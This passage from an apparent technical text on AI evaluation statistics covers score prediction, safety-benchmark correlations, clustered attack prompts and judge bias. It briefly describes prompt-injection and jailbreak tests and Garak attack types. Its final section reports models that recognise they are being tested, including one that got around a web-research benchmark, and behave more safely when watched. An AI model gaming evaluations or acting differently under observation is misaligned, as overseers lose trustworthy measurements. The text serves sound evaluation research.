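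*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested this kind of transfer with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method predicted a target model's full score from its results on up to 50 items and the complete results of a set of source models. When sources and targets were drawn at random from the same pool, a method based on item response theory reduced the average error by 30% compared with averaging 50 random items. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small, reduced it by 37% with randomly chosen items. When the targets were the best performers and the sources were weaker, most methods no longer beat the plain average.

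One method, augmented inverse propensity weighting, kept an advantage, though usually a modest one. It predicts the new system's result on every item from the source models' results, then uses these predictions to correct the plain average of the sampled items, just as automatic scores on 1,000 runs corrected the average of 100 expert marks. If the predictions are too low for a strong system, most of that error cancels.

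*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) reported that predictions from item response theory stayed about as accurate on language models up to three months newer, and up to six months newer on one benchmark. The two findings are compatible because a newer model on a public leaderboard isn't necessarily stronger than all the earlier ones. Tironi and colleagues cite the negative result, but they also cite a 2026 study by Cordero Encinar and colleagues in which choosing items adaptively beat the random average for stronger models.

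The LEGO-IRT newcomers were easy cases because each had close relatives among the 65 reference models. GPT-4.1, for example, had GPT-4.1 mini. The newest reference model dates from August 2025, so someone scoring a later frontier system should expect the harder case, where the system has no close relatives in the reference set. A simple precaution is to report the plain average score on the sampled items next to the LEGO-IRT estimate and investigate any large gap.

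An evaluator who only wants to predict the average score on one benchmark may not need item response theory. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) used 30 source models and sampled 5% of the items. They found that regression on the scores for well-chosen items, including pairs of items, predicted full scores better than methods based on item response theory.

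### Overall and domain scores from 4,272 models

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, also use other systems to improve each score, but without a prior for abilities. Their data are pass/fail answers from 4,272 language models to 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects. Each subject $t$ has its own two-parameter model and its own list of abilities $\theta_t$, one for each language model. The method also estimates a list of overall abilities $\theta_G$, and chooses all the parameters to minimise

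$$\sum_t \frac{L_t}{J_t} + \lambda \sum_t \sqrt{1-r_t^2}.$$

$L_t$ measures how badly the model fits subject $t$ (its negative log-likelihood), $J_t$ is the number of questions in that subject, and $r_t$ is the correlation between $\theta_t$ and $\theta_G$ across the language models. With $\lambda=0$ the subjects are separate, and with a very large $\lambda$ they all share one ability. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on held-out answers, selects a value in between.

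This serves the same purpose as partial pooling. In simulations with 100 systems and 18 domains of 50 to 100 items each, it estimated domain abilities much better than separate models did. It made less difference to the overall score, which is easy to estimate from so many items.

The overall ability is also more clearly defined than $\psi$. It is the list with the smallest total distance from the domain abilities, and it needs no prior to divide a sum. However, the method gives point estimates without a posterior and handles only pass/fail results, whereas LEGO-IRT provides intervals for each ability and can combine graded and pass/fail items.

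Xie and colleagues' definition makes the overall score behave more like a median than an average. Setting the derivative of the penalty to zero shows that $\theta_G$ is a weighted sum of the domain abilities, with weights proportional to $r_t/\sqrt{1-r_t^2}$. The median subject has a correlation of 0.994 with the overall ability. College mathematics has the lowest correlation, 0.66, so it gets about a tenth of the median subject's weight. An evaluator who cares about mathematics needs the mathematics score, because the overall score barely reflects what is distinctive about mathematics.

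The high correlations are partly due to the method, because the penalty pulls the subjects together. Professional psychology ends up identical to the overall ability to three decimal places. Still, the raw subject scores have a median correlation of 0.92, so most of the similarity is real. Forcing all subjects to share one ability distorts the ranking, and 271 language models fall by more than 1,000 places. Many of them did well on questions that seem uninformative under a single ability but are informative within their own subject.

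About 98% of the 4,272 language models are community variants built from a small number of base models, so the correlations across them show more about how those variants differ than about how the next independently trained system will. Seventeen of the top 20 come from one fine-tuned series whose results leaderboard users had already questioned. If those models had trained on the test questions, their answers would distort the estimated difficulties used to score a new system that had never seen the questions.

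## Safety scores whose correlations do not carry over

The seven text metrics of LEGO-IRT all scored the same summaries and translations, so good systems did well on all of them. Correlations between capability and safety scores were mostly weak or unstable in four studies from 2026, and one of the strongest came partly from a scoring rule. Safety tests often need experts, while capability results are cheap and plentiful, so a reliable correlation learned from other companies' models would let evaluators use capability results to sharpen a safety estimate.

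### The cost of a wrong correlation

Suppose capability and safety scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points across comparable systems. The evaluator knows that a new system's capability is 20 points above average. Its true safety score is average. A short safety test also gives the average, with a sampling error of 10 points (about 24 items at a pass rate of 60%).

An evaluator who assumes no correlation gets a safety estimate at the average, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. An evaluator who assumes a correlation of 0.7 expects a safety score $0.7 \times 20 = 14$ points above average before the test, with a variance of $100(1-0.7^2) = 51$. Adding the test result gives

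$$\hat\theta = \frac{14/51 + 0/100}{1/51 + 1/100} = 9.3, \qquad \text{SD} = \left(\frac{1}{51}+\frac{1}{100}\right)^{-1/2} = 5.8.$$

The estimate is 9 points too high, and its smaller standard deviation makes it look more reliable. If the firm requires a score at least 5 points above average, the probability that the system qualifies rises from 24% to 77%. The error falls to 4.6 points with 96 safety items and to 1.0 with 600.

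This system is an unlucky case because most systems are closer to average in capability. The next table gives the typical (root mean square) error over all systems, in points, for the same 24-item test.

| Assumed correlation | SD the model reports | Typical error if the truth is −0.3 | If it is 0 | If it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.35 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
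| 0.7 | 5.8 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 5.8 |

Assuming a correlation of 0.7 improves the estimate by 1.3 points if the true correlation is 0.7 and worsens it by 1.7 points if the true correlation is zero. Assuming 0.35 gives more than half of that improvement in the first case and worsens the estimate by only 0.3 points in the second. So assuming a modest correlation carries fairly little risk, but assuming a high one requires good evidence.

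### Correlations from a handful of models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether four agent-safety benchmarks can substitute for one another. R-Judge has a model read records of agents' actions and label each safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes. The researchers tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured each model's capability with MMLU and GPQA.

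Specificity on R-Judge is the share of harmless records that a model labels as harmless. Its rank correlation (a correlation between two orderings) with safety on AgentHarm was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18 models.

The first correlation, −0.64, was not strong evidence because it came from only seven models, and its rough 95% interval runs from −0.94 to about 0.2. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as many as two unrelated rankings would produce. Eighteen models is still a small sample, and leaving out each developer's models in turn gave estimates from −0.22 to +0.39.

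The benchmarks order the models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but labelled only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. Too few items per test can't explain the disagreement, because scores from random halves of the items agreed closely on each of the three benchmarks that most models completed, with a reliability of at least 0.96.

R-Judge's correlation with capability also depended on how the researchers summarised a single set of answers. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on harmless and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU. Specificity, calculated from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16, down from 0.85 across the first nine models. An evaluator who looks up "the correlation between R-Judge and capability" could therefore borrow a lot of information from capability scores or very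 little, depending on which summary was used.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. This kind of safety had a correlation of −0.44 with capability in the original 21 models and 0.07 in 19 models added later. The samples are too small to say whether the relation changed. But someone evaluating the next model has to choose a correlation, and these two would move the safety estimate in opposite directions.

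Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested twelve more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to reach performance targets. They measured agreement between the benchmarks with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all four rank the models identically. They found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), below the average of 0.25 for four unrelated rankings.

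That figure covers only 11 models, because one could not complete AgentHarm, and ten of the 11 tied on InjecAgent with no successful attacks. Recalculating W from the published, rounded scores gives 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties. Without InjecAgent, W is also 0.19, below the average of 0.33 expected from three unrelated rankings. The conclusion that these benchmarks don't agree on which models are safer still holds.

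Opposed rankings also lower W, however, so a low W doesn't necessarily mean that the rankings are unrelated. AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench tended to rank the models in opposite orders (a Kendall correlation of −0.53), though the correlation was not significant after correction for the six pairs compared. Grok 4.20 was the safest model on AgentDojo and the least safe on both AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench.

### Tests with the same label

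Restricting a joint model to safety tests, or even to tests of the same danger, does not ensure that their scores can be pooled. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test prompt injection, but in the study by Li and colleagues they gave opposite results for some of the best models. None of the 50 InjecAgent attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while essentially all of the 250 AgentDojo attacks did. A joint model that pools these two scores towards a common mean would move both towards a value that is wrong for both tests.

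Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from the middling ones, and four whose scores mostly reflected whether a model followed the answer format. Among the remaining 48, capability tests of the same concept ranked the models fairly consistently, but safety tests of the same concept were often weakly correlated. Some pairs of refusal, bias or safety-detection tests had correlations near or below zero.

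They repeated the comparison with individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that had right/wrong items. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one item response model that gave each language model a single ability for both tests, and another that gave it a separate ability for each. They then used both to predict held-out answers and measured the AUC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of being correct than a wrong answer does. Separate abilities raised the AUC by an average of 0.012 for two capability tests of the same concept and 0.032 for two safety tests of the same concept. Both gains are small, but sharing one ability loses more information about safety than about capability.

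The largest gain from separate abilities, 0.062, was between tests of refusal and tests of over-refusal (declining harmless requests). Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so good scores on one test go with bad scores on the other. A single ability cannot express this inverse relation. Unlike partial pooling, a bivariate model with a free correlation could learn from it.

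Some safety tests were more similar to capability tests than to one another. Modeling separate abilities for an ethics test and a capability test improved the AUC by only 0.012, the same as for two capability tests. Accuracy on BBQ, a well-known bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must identify who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly.

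Reasoning scores can therefore help to predict a system's BBQ accuracy, which is a legitimate use of the correlation if the evaluator wants to know that score. But BBQ accuracy largely reflects reasoning, so a more precise estimate of it is not necessarily a more precise estimate of bias.

### Correlations that come from scoring rules

A strong correlation across models can also result from how testers count unusual responses. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models for dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology. It measured each model's knowledge, its defence against five rounds of increasingly insistent requests, and the severity of its answers when it complied. The three rank correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, with very wide intervals. The largest, between knowledge and defence, had an interval from 0.02 to 0.88. Claude Opus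 4 and DeepSeek V3 had almost identical knowledge scores but were 30 points apart on the 100-point defence scale.

Defence and expected harm had a much stronger correlation, at −0.855. Expected harm is the share of requests that a model answers multiplied by the severity of its answers. Some correlation is natural, since a model that resists pressure should also answer fewer dangerous requests. But both measures also count an empty response as safe, so a dropped reply improves the score on either test, whatever the model itself would have done. Three Claude models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of the turns in the defence test, which Jin and colleagues attribute to filtering outside the model.

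An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two safety measures are completely unrelated in the replies that systems actually give, each with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Half of the systems always reply. For the other half, a filter drops 70% of the replies, and both measures count those as safe. The filtered systems then average $70\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 88\%$ on both measures. This gap of 28 points adds $14^2 = 196$ to the covariance and to each variance. The variance within the two halves is 100 and $0.3^2 \times 100 = 9$, or 54.5 on average, so the correlation is

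$$\frac{196}{196 + 54.5} = 0.78.$$

Among systems with the same filter, the correlation is still zero. An evaluator who knows how often the new system returns an empty response should use that rate, because the 0.78 adds no further information. The empty responses protect users while the filter is in place, but the estimate would be far too optimistic for a customer whose version has no filter.

Other scoring rules lower the correlation between safety scores and capability. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safe if the agent attempts it and fails, so a weak model can look safe. This may explain why Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the three Llama models, came first. InjecAgent scores only valid outputs, and Llama 3.1 8B produced one on 116 of 300 items. It resisted 32% of the attacks on those items, but its score over all 300 would be 12% if invalid outputs counted as successful attacks and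 74% if they counted as safe. Across models, the share of valid outputs correlated with capability at 0.55, so the rule for invalid outputs affects how closely the safety score follows capability.

The format of a test can have a similar effect. Desai and colleagues found that scores for gender bias and race bias from the same benchmark were more alike than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks. They also found that, across pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format predicted a high correlation better than a shared concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they classified format only by whether a language model scored the test, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero.

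The comparison of bias tests is better evidence than the regression, in which language models scored all but one of the refusal tests and no other tests. The regression's coefficient for format therefore also measures the difference between refusal and capability.

### The case for pooling

Some safety scores are correlated across models. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate jailbreak test, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's refusals of forbidden requests. After adjustment for MMLU and GPQA, the two scores had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. The interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), but a common cause is plausible because both tests measure a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. In the study by Li and colleagues, model rankings were similar across four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, with Kendall correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. Results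 on injection attacks in a banking task could therefore reasonably inform an estimate for travel bookings.

Agreement can be closer still within a single benchmark. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, estimated a "latent safety ability" for each model on each of six safety benchmarks. On every benchmark, the rank correlation between this ability and the plain safety score was at least 0.97. This agreement is weaker evidence for a single cause than it seems, because the ability and the score summarise the same answers. Spagliardi and colleagues don't extend the idea across benchmarks, since these target different kinds of harm.

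Weak correlations between safety benchmarks don't necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It combines five signs that are each worth measuring even if they aren't correlated. Safety may likewise consist of several properties, and an agent that refuses harmful requests can still be easy to deceive with a planted email. If safety does, disagreement between benchmarks can reflect real differences in how systems behave.

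A weak correlation is not a reason to avoid joint models, because a model with a low correlation borrows almost no information from one score to estimate another. In a bivariate model with a correlation of 0.2, knowing the second score exactly reduces the prior standard deviation of the first by only 2%. The danger comes from models that fix a high correlation in advance. The HiBayES priors imply a correlation of about 0.99 between any two tests, so they would create this problem if an analyst applied them to capability and safety scores together.

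### Priors that limit borrowing

The simplest safeguard is to pool only within groups that the evaluator defines before seeing the results, as HIP-LLM does with its domains. AgentDojo's workplaces could form one group, AgentHarm and the jailbreak test a second, and the capability tests a third. But estimates for small groups depend heavily on the prior for the spread, and grouping tests by label can be wrong. For example, it would have put InjecAgent and AgentDojo together under "prompt injection".

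A heavy-tailed prior keeps the tests in one group but limits how far an unusual score can move. The usual normal prior gives almost no probability to true scores far from the common mean, so it pulls each test toward the mean in proportion to its distance. Student's t distribution has thicker tails, which make such scores uncommon but plausible. Suppose the common mean is 70%, the scale of the prior is 8 points, and a safety test has a sampling error of 5 points.

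| Observed safety score | Estimate with a normal prior | Estimate with a t prior (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.8% | 62.6% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 42.9% |

The two priors give nearly the same estimate for a score of 60%. At 40%, the normal prior raises the score by 8.4 points and the t prior by only 2.9. But the t prior keeps an unusual score close to its observed value only if the test is precise enough to show that the score differs from the others. For the system that passed 5 of 12 items, the normal prior with the same mean and scale gives an estimate of 62% and the t prior gives 58%, both far above the observed 42%.

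Mixture priors include the choice between pooling and not pooling in the model. Each metric belongs to the common distribution with some probability and otherwise has its own vague prior. Fitting the model to the data updates that probability. Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed this approach in 2016 for early cancer trials with several groups of patients, where a drug may work in most groups and fail in one.

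In the example of the system with average safety and high capability, the evaluator could give equal prior probability to a correlation of 0.7 and to no correlation. The observed safety score is more likely if there is no correlation, so the probability of the 0.7 correlation falls from 50% to 38%. The estimate is 3.5 points above average instead of 9.3, and its standard deviation is 8.0 instead of 5.8. The larger standard deviation is appropriate because the evaluator is unsure whether capability is relevant. The 24 items changed the probability by only 12 percentage points, so the result depends largely on the evaluator's initial 50%.

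Results from other models can be better evidence about whether to borrow than one short test. The evaluator can put the mixture on the correlation itself, for instance with a 50% probability that it is exactly zero and the other 50% spread evenly from −1 to 1. With the seven models that Wang and colleagues had at first, this prior would have left the probability of no correlation at about 46% and given an average correlation of about −0.23 instead of −0.64, so the evaluator would have borrowed a little. With all 18 models, the probability of no correlation would have risen to about three quarters and the average would have been close to zero, so the evaluator would have borrowed almost nothing.

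## Similar prompts and a shared judge

Rules that count an empty reply as safe can make two safety scores look related across systems. Even for a single system, a test with many versions of the same prompt makes the result look more certain than it is. Using one language model to grade all the metrics can also make them look more alike than they are.

### Prompts that succeed or fail together

Tests of how well a model resists attack often contain many versions of one trick, because their writers start from a known weakness and vary the wording. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, studied four attack sets from Garak, a tool that scans language models for security weaknesses. The attacks are meant to make a model print control codes that can disrupt other software, output stray data when told to repeat a word forever, obey an instruction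 hidden in a translation task, or use JavaScript packages that don't exist. Each set has 36 to 64 prompts, and the researchers ran every prompt 25 times on two small language models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B.

They found similar prompts with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm merges the most similar prompts, then the most similar groups, until $S$ clusters remain. With $x_i$ successful attacks in the 25 runs of prompt $i$, the model is

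$$
x_i \sim \text{Binomial}(25, p_k) \ \text{ for each prompt } i \text{ in cluster } k, \qquad p_k \sim \text{Beta}(1,1), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} p_k.
$$

All prompts in a cluster share one success probability, and the overall rate $\bar p$ is the plain average over clusters. The number of clusters, $S$, is unknown, so it has a prior centred on about half the number of prompts. The software tries many values of $S$ and gives more weight to those that make the observed counts more probable. A clustering that puts a prompt with 24 successes in the same cluster as one with none gets very little weight.

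The reported improvement of 4% to 73% is the reduction in mean absolute error in predicting prompts left out of the fit, compared with using one success rate for every prompt. The smallest gain was on the translation attacks and the largest on the control codes, both on Mamba. These are errors for single prompts, so the figures don't mean that the estimate of the overall success rate became up to 73% more accurate. Llewellyn and colleagues also made the test easier by using human labels to spread each group of similar prompts over the training and test data. The training data therefore usually contained prompts very similar to the ones being predicted.

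Averaging over clusters also changes what the overall rate means, because ten versions of one trick count once. The control-code attacks succeeded in 31% of runs on Mamba and 21% on Pythia. With clusters from the embeddings, the rates were 26% and 24%. With hand-drawn clusters, they were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order of the two models.

The clustered model gave narrower intervals than the conventional ones in all eight combinations of attack set and language model, even though it finds fewer independent prompts, which might be expected to widen them. For the control codes on Mamba, the conventional interval ran from 22% to 40% and the clustered one from 24% to 28%. The clustered interval treats the tricks in the test as fixed, so it describes benchmark accuracy and is too narrow for generalized accuracy.

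### The effective sample size

Suppose a test has $n$ prompts in clusters of $m$. Each result has variance $\sigma^2$, any two results in one cluster have correlation $r$, and different clusters are independent. The sum of the results in one cluster then has $m$ variance terms and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms:

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\big[1+(m-1)r\big].$$

Adding up the $n/m$ clusters and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average,

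$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(m-1)r\big].$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent prompts would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With 200 prompts in clusters of 10 and $r = 0.3$, the divisor is 3.7 and the effective sample size is about 54. At a pass rate of 60%, the 95% interval widens from ±7 to ±13 percentage points.

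Writing more versions of the same 20 tricks helps little, since the effective sample size cannot exceed $20/0.3$, or 67. Adding 20 new tricks with ten versions each would double the effective sample size from 54 to 108. Llewellyn and colleagues use the number of clusters as the effective sample size, and by that measure the usual prompt count was 1.3 to 5.6 times too high. This corresponds to $r = 1$, where every prompt in a cluster gives the same result, so it is the largest possible correction for clusters of equal size.

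Clusters also make large chance correlations between metrics more common. If two unrelated metrics are scored on the same $n$ prompts, grouped in clusters of $m$, the variance of their sample correlation is roughly $[1+(m-1)r_1r_2]/n$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are each metric's correlation between scores in the same cluster. For 200 independent prompts, 95% of chance correlations lie between −0.14 and 0.14. With clusters of 10 and both within-cluster correlations at 0.8, the range is −0.36 to 0.36. An evaluator can allow for this by adding an effect for each cluster to the hierarchical model, alongside the task effects.

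### A regression model for judges

Many evaluators use a language model as the judge of another model's answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* lists some known biases: judges tend to give higher marks to answers from their own model family, to longer answers and to certain styles or keywords. The institute's method for measuring such biases, which Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe in full, is a regression that estimates the judge's behaviour and the system's performance together. For marks from 1 to 10, one version is

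$$
\text{logit}\,P(\text{mark}_i \le j) = c_j - \phi_i, \qquad
\phi_i = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{system}} + \beta_{\text{item}} + \beta_{\text{grader, item}}.
$$

The hidden score $\phi_i$ is continuous, and the cutpoints $c_1,\dots,c_9$ divide it into ten marks. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, so the step from 5 to 6 can be larger than the step from 9 to 10. The grader term measures how generous a grader is, the system term how good the system's answers are, and the item term how easy the question is. The last term lets a grader be unusually strict or generous on particular questions. Another version has a term for each pair of grader and system, which can reveal a judge that favours systems from its own family. Each of these effects has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

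All the examples use simulated data about a fictional researcher who marks answers alongside automatic judges. In one, the judge gives lower marks than she does. In another, two judges seem to favour systems from their own families, but the intervals overlap too much for a firm conclusion. In a third, a judge prefers longer answers. The most useful example measures agreement between graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha is below zero, but the regression shows that the graders differ mostly because some are consistently stricter than others, and removing the grader effects raises alpha substantially. These examples show that the regression can recover effects built into the data, but they provide no evidence about how biased real judges are.

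With only one system, the system term merges with the intercept $\beta_0$, and a judge's favouritism towards that system merges with the judge's general generosity. This does not distort the system's score, because only the sum of the two biases needs correcting. But if there is also only one judge, the data cannot separate the judge's generosity from the quality of the answers, and the priors alone determine how the scores are divided between the two.

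Real judges can differ widely. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most generous judges were 219 points apart, although each judge's marks correlated about equally well with human marks (0.47 to 0.56). Replacing a judge with a newer version moved the marks by up to 133 points, which could easily be mistaken for a change in the system under test.

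The choice of judge matters much less when the correct answer is available. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges with a marking scheme based on official exam answers gave nearly identical marks, and the choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variance. Without the scheme, their marks differed more. The office agent's quality and harm ratings are probably closer to the second case, since most office tasks have no official answer.

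### Bias that more prompts cannot remove

Suppose a judge gives every answer half a mark too much, and its marks have a standard deviation of 2. The average of $n$ marks has a standard error of $2/\sqrt n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows, but the bias of half a mark remains. More data therefore narrow the interval around the wrong value, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean 76% of the time with 25 answers, 29% with 100 and almost never with 1,000.

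Comparisons between systems have a similar limit if a judge favours some systems over others. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that, with one judge and an unlimited number of items, the reliability of the scores approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of real differences between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ the variance of the judge's favouritism. In its example, two judges with 30 items were as reliable (0.75) as one judge with 77 items. No number of items could bring the single judge to 0.80.

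Human marks on a random sample of answers can correct a constant bias, as in the design where 100 expert marks corrected 1,000 automatic ones. AI researchers use a closely related method called prediction-powered inference. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives. For several measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when judge and humans agreed almost perfectly, presumably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the judge has little random error. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if its squared correlation with human marks is at least 0.4.

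In Sunkavalli's study, calibrating with only 30 to 100 human-marked essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. Repeated marking by the same judge made its marks more stable but no more accurate.

### Two metrics marked by one judge

A constant bias shifts the averages but creates no correlation between metrics within one system. An error that varies from run to run does. Suppose a judge marks every run for accuracy and clarity, and that the two true qualities, $q_1$ and $q_2$, are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The judge is also swayed by something irrelevant, such as a confident tone, which adds the same error $e$ with variance 0.5 to both marks. The marks are $q_1+e$ and $q_2+e$. Their covariance is 0.5 and each has variance 1.5, so their correlation is

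$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1.5\times1.5}} = 0.33.$$

If the second metric were harm, a favourable impression would lower the rating, and the correlation would be −0.33. The firm might then conclude that the agent's better work is safer, even though quality and harm are unrelated.

Suppose instead that the two qualities really correlate at 0.5, and that the judge makes a separate error with variance 0.5 on each. The marks again have variance 1.5 and covariance 0.5. If everything is normally distributed, the two cases produce the same distribution of marks, so no number of runs can distinguish them. A joint model must therefore assume how much of the covariance comes from the judge. LEGO-IRT, for example, assumes that metrics are independent given ability, which rules out a shared error.

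Psychologists call it a halo effect when a general impression influences separate ratings. Sunkavalli roughly halved the effect by asking the judge for each rating in a separate call, and found no credible evidence that it was stronger in language models than in trained human markers. Separate calls should help with an impression formed during one reading, but they would not remove a stable preference, such as one for long answers, that recurs in every call.

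An evaluator can estimate the true covariance by using a different grader for each metric. If the judge marks accuracy and a person marks clarity, the marks are $q_1+e$ and $q_2+f$. When the errors $e$ and $f$ are independent, the covariance of the marks equals the covariance of the qualities, which is zero in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske used this logic in the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which they proposed in 1959 and Desai and colleagues adapted to AI benchmarks. The evaluator can also have people mark both metrics on some runs. If their marks had no error, about 30 runs would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero four times out of five.

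Human marks are not always independent of the judge's, since a confident tone may sway people too. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) offers a way to estimate how far trusted labels and judges share errors, but assumes that a single common factor explains the dependence.

### Different judges with the same mistakes

A second language model is cheaper than a human judge, but the two models may make much the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For a single cluster of nine judges, the effective-sample-size formula gives $9/(1+8\times0.39)$, or about 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority was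 right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

Stronger judges can make even more similar mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known winners. Each judge was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Leading models' errors correlated at only 0.07 on average with those of small open models. In one set of simulated comparisons between systems with ten small judges, 28% were significant only if the researchers counted every vote as independent.

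These correlations come from right-or-wrong verdicts, but they give an idea of how much a second judge would help with accuracy and clarity. If the two judges' errors correlate at 0.56, a covariance of $0.56\times0.5 = 0.28$ remains between unrelated qualities, and the false correlation falls from 0.33 to 0.19. If the errors correlate at 0.07, the false correlation falls to 0.02. The evaluator should therefore choose a second judge whose errors differ from the first one's on a sample with trusted labels. A judge from a different company may still make similar errors, and a less correlated judge may be less accurate.

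Mistakes that the judge shares with the system under test also matter. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, measured how often pairs of 18 language models failed the same easy questions, or chose the same wrong answer, beyond what chance and difficulty would explain. They then had three models judge answers to other questions. The more mistakes a judge shared with a model, the less reliable its approval of that model's answers tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 for the two measures. The models' ability could explain part of this, because approval is less reliable for weak models whose answers are mostly wrong. Using the measures to reweight the judges' votes raised accuracy by 3.5 points over a simple majority, but weighting by each judge's accuracy alone raised it by 3.4.

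### Shared causes outside the grader

All the metrics usually depend on one test harness, the software that gives tasks to the system and records what happens. Suppose the harness stops any run after ten minutes. A stopped run fails the task, gets a low quality mark and does no further damage. The three metrics then move together, even with a perfect grader, for a reason unrelated to the system's skill or caution.

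Training on the test material is another shared cause. Kuai and colleagues note that such contamination raises both scores and agreement between models, and that checks for copied text can miss paraphrased questions. If the developer trained the office agent on good solutions to the 200 tasks, the agent would pass more of them, produce better work and do less damage, but only on tasks like these.

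A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a web research test, and got around it. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

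Developers typically measure whether a system recognizes a test by having a language model search the system's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains. This method misses any recognition the system does not put into words, and it adds another automatic judge to the evaluation.

Studies disagree on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that remarks about testing had little effect on the benchmark answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such remarks were associated with safer behaviour across models and raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5. In a third study, training on invented documents about how evaluations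 work made models score as safer without any such remarks. In a study of 37 open-weight models, the models' guesses about whether they were being tested depended mostly on the benchmark's format. Safety tests that share a familiar format could therefore all trigger the same change in behaviour.

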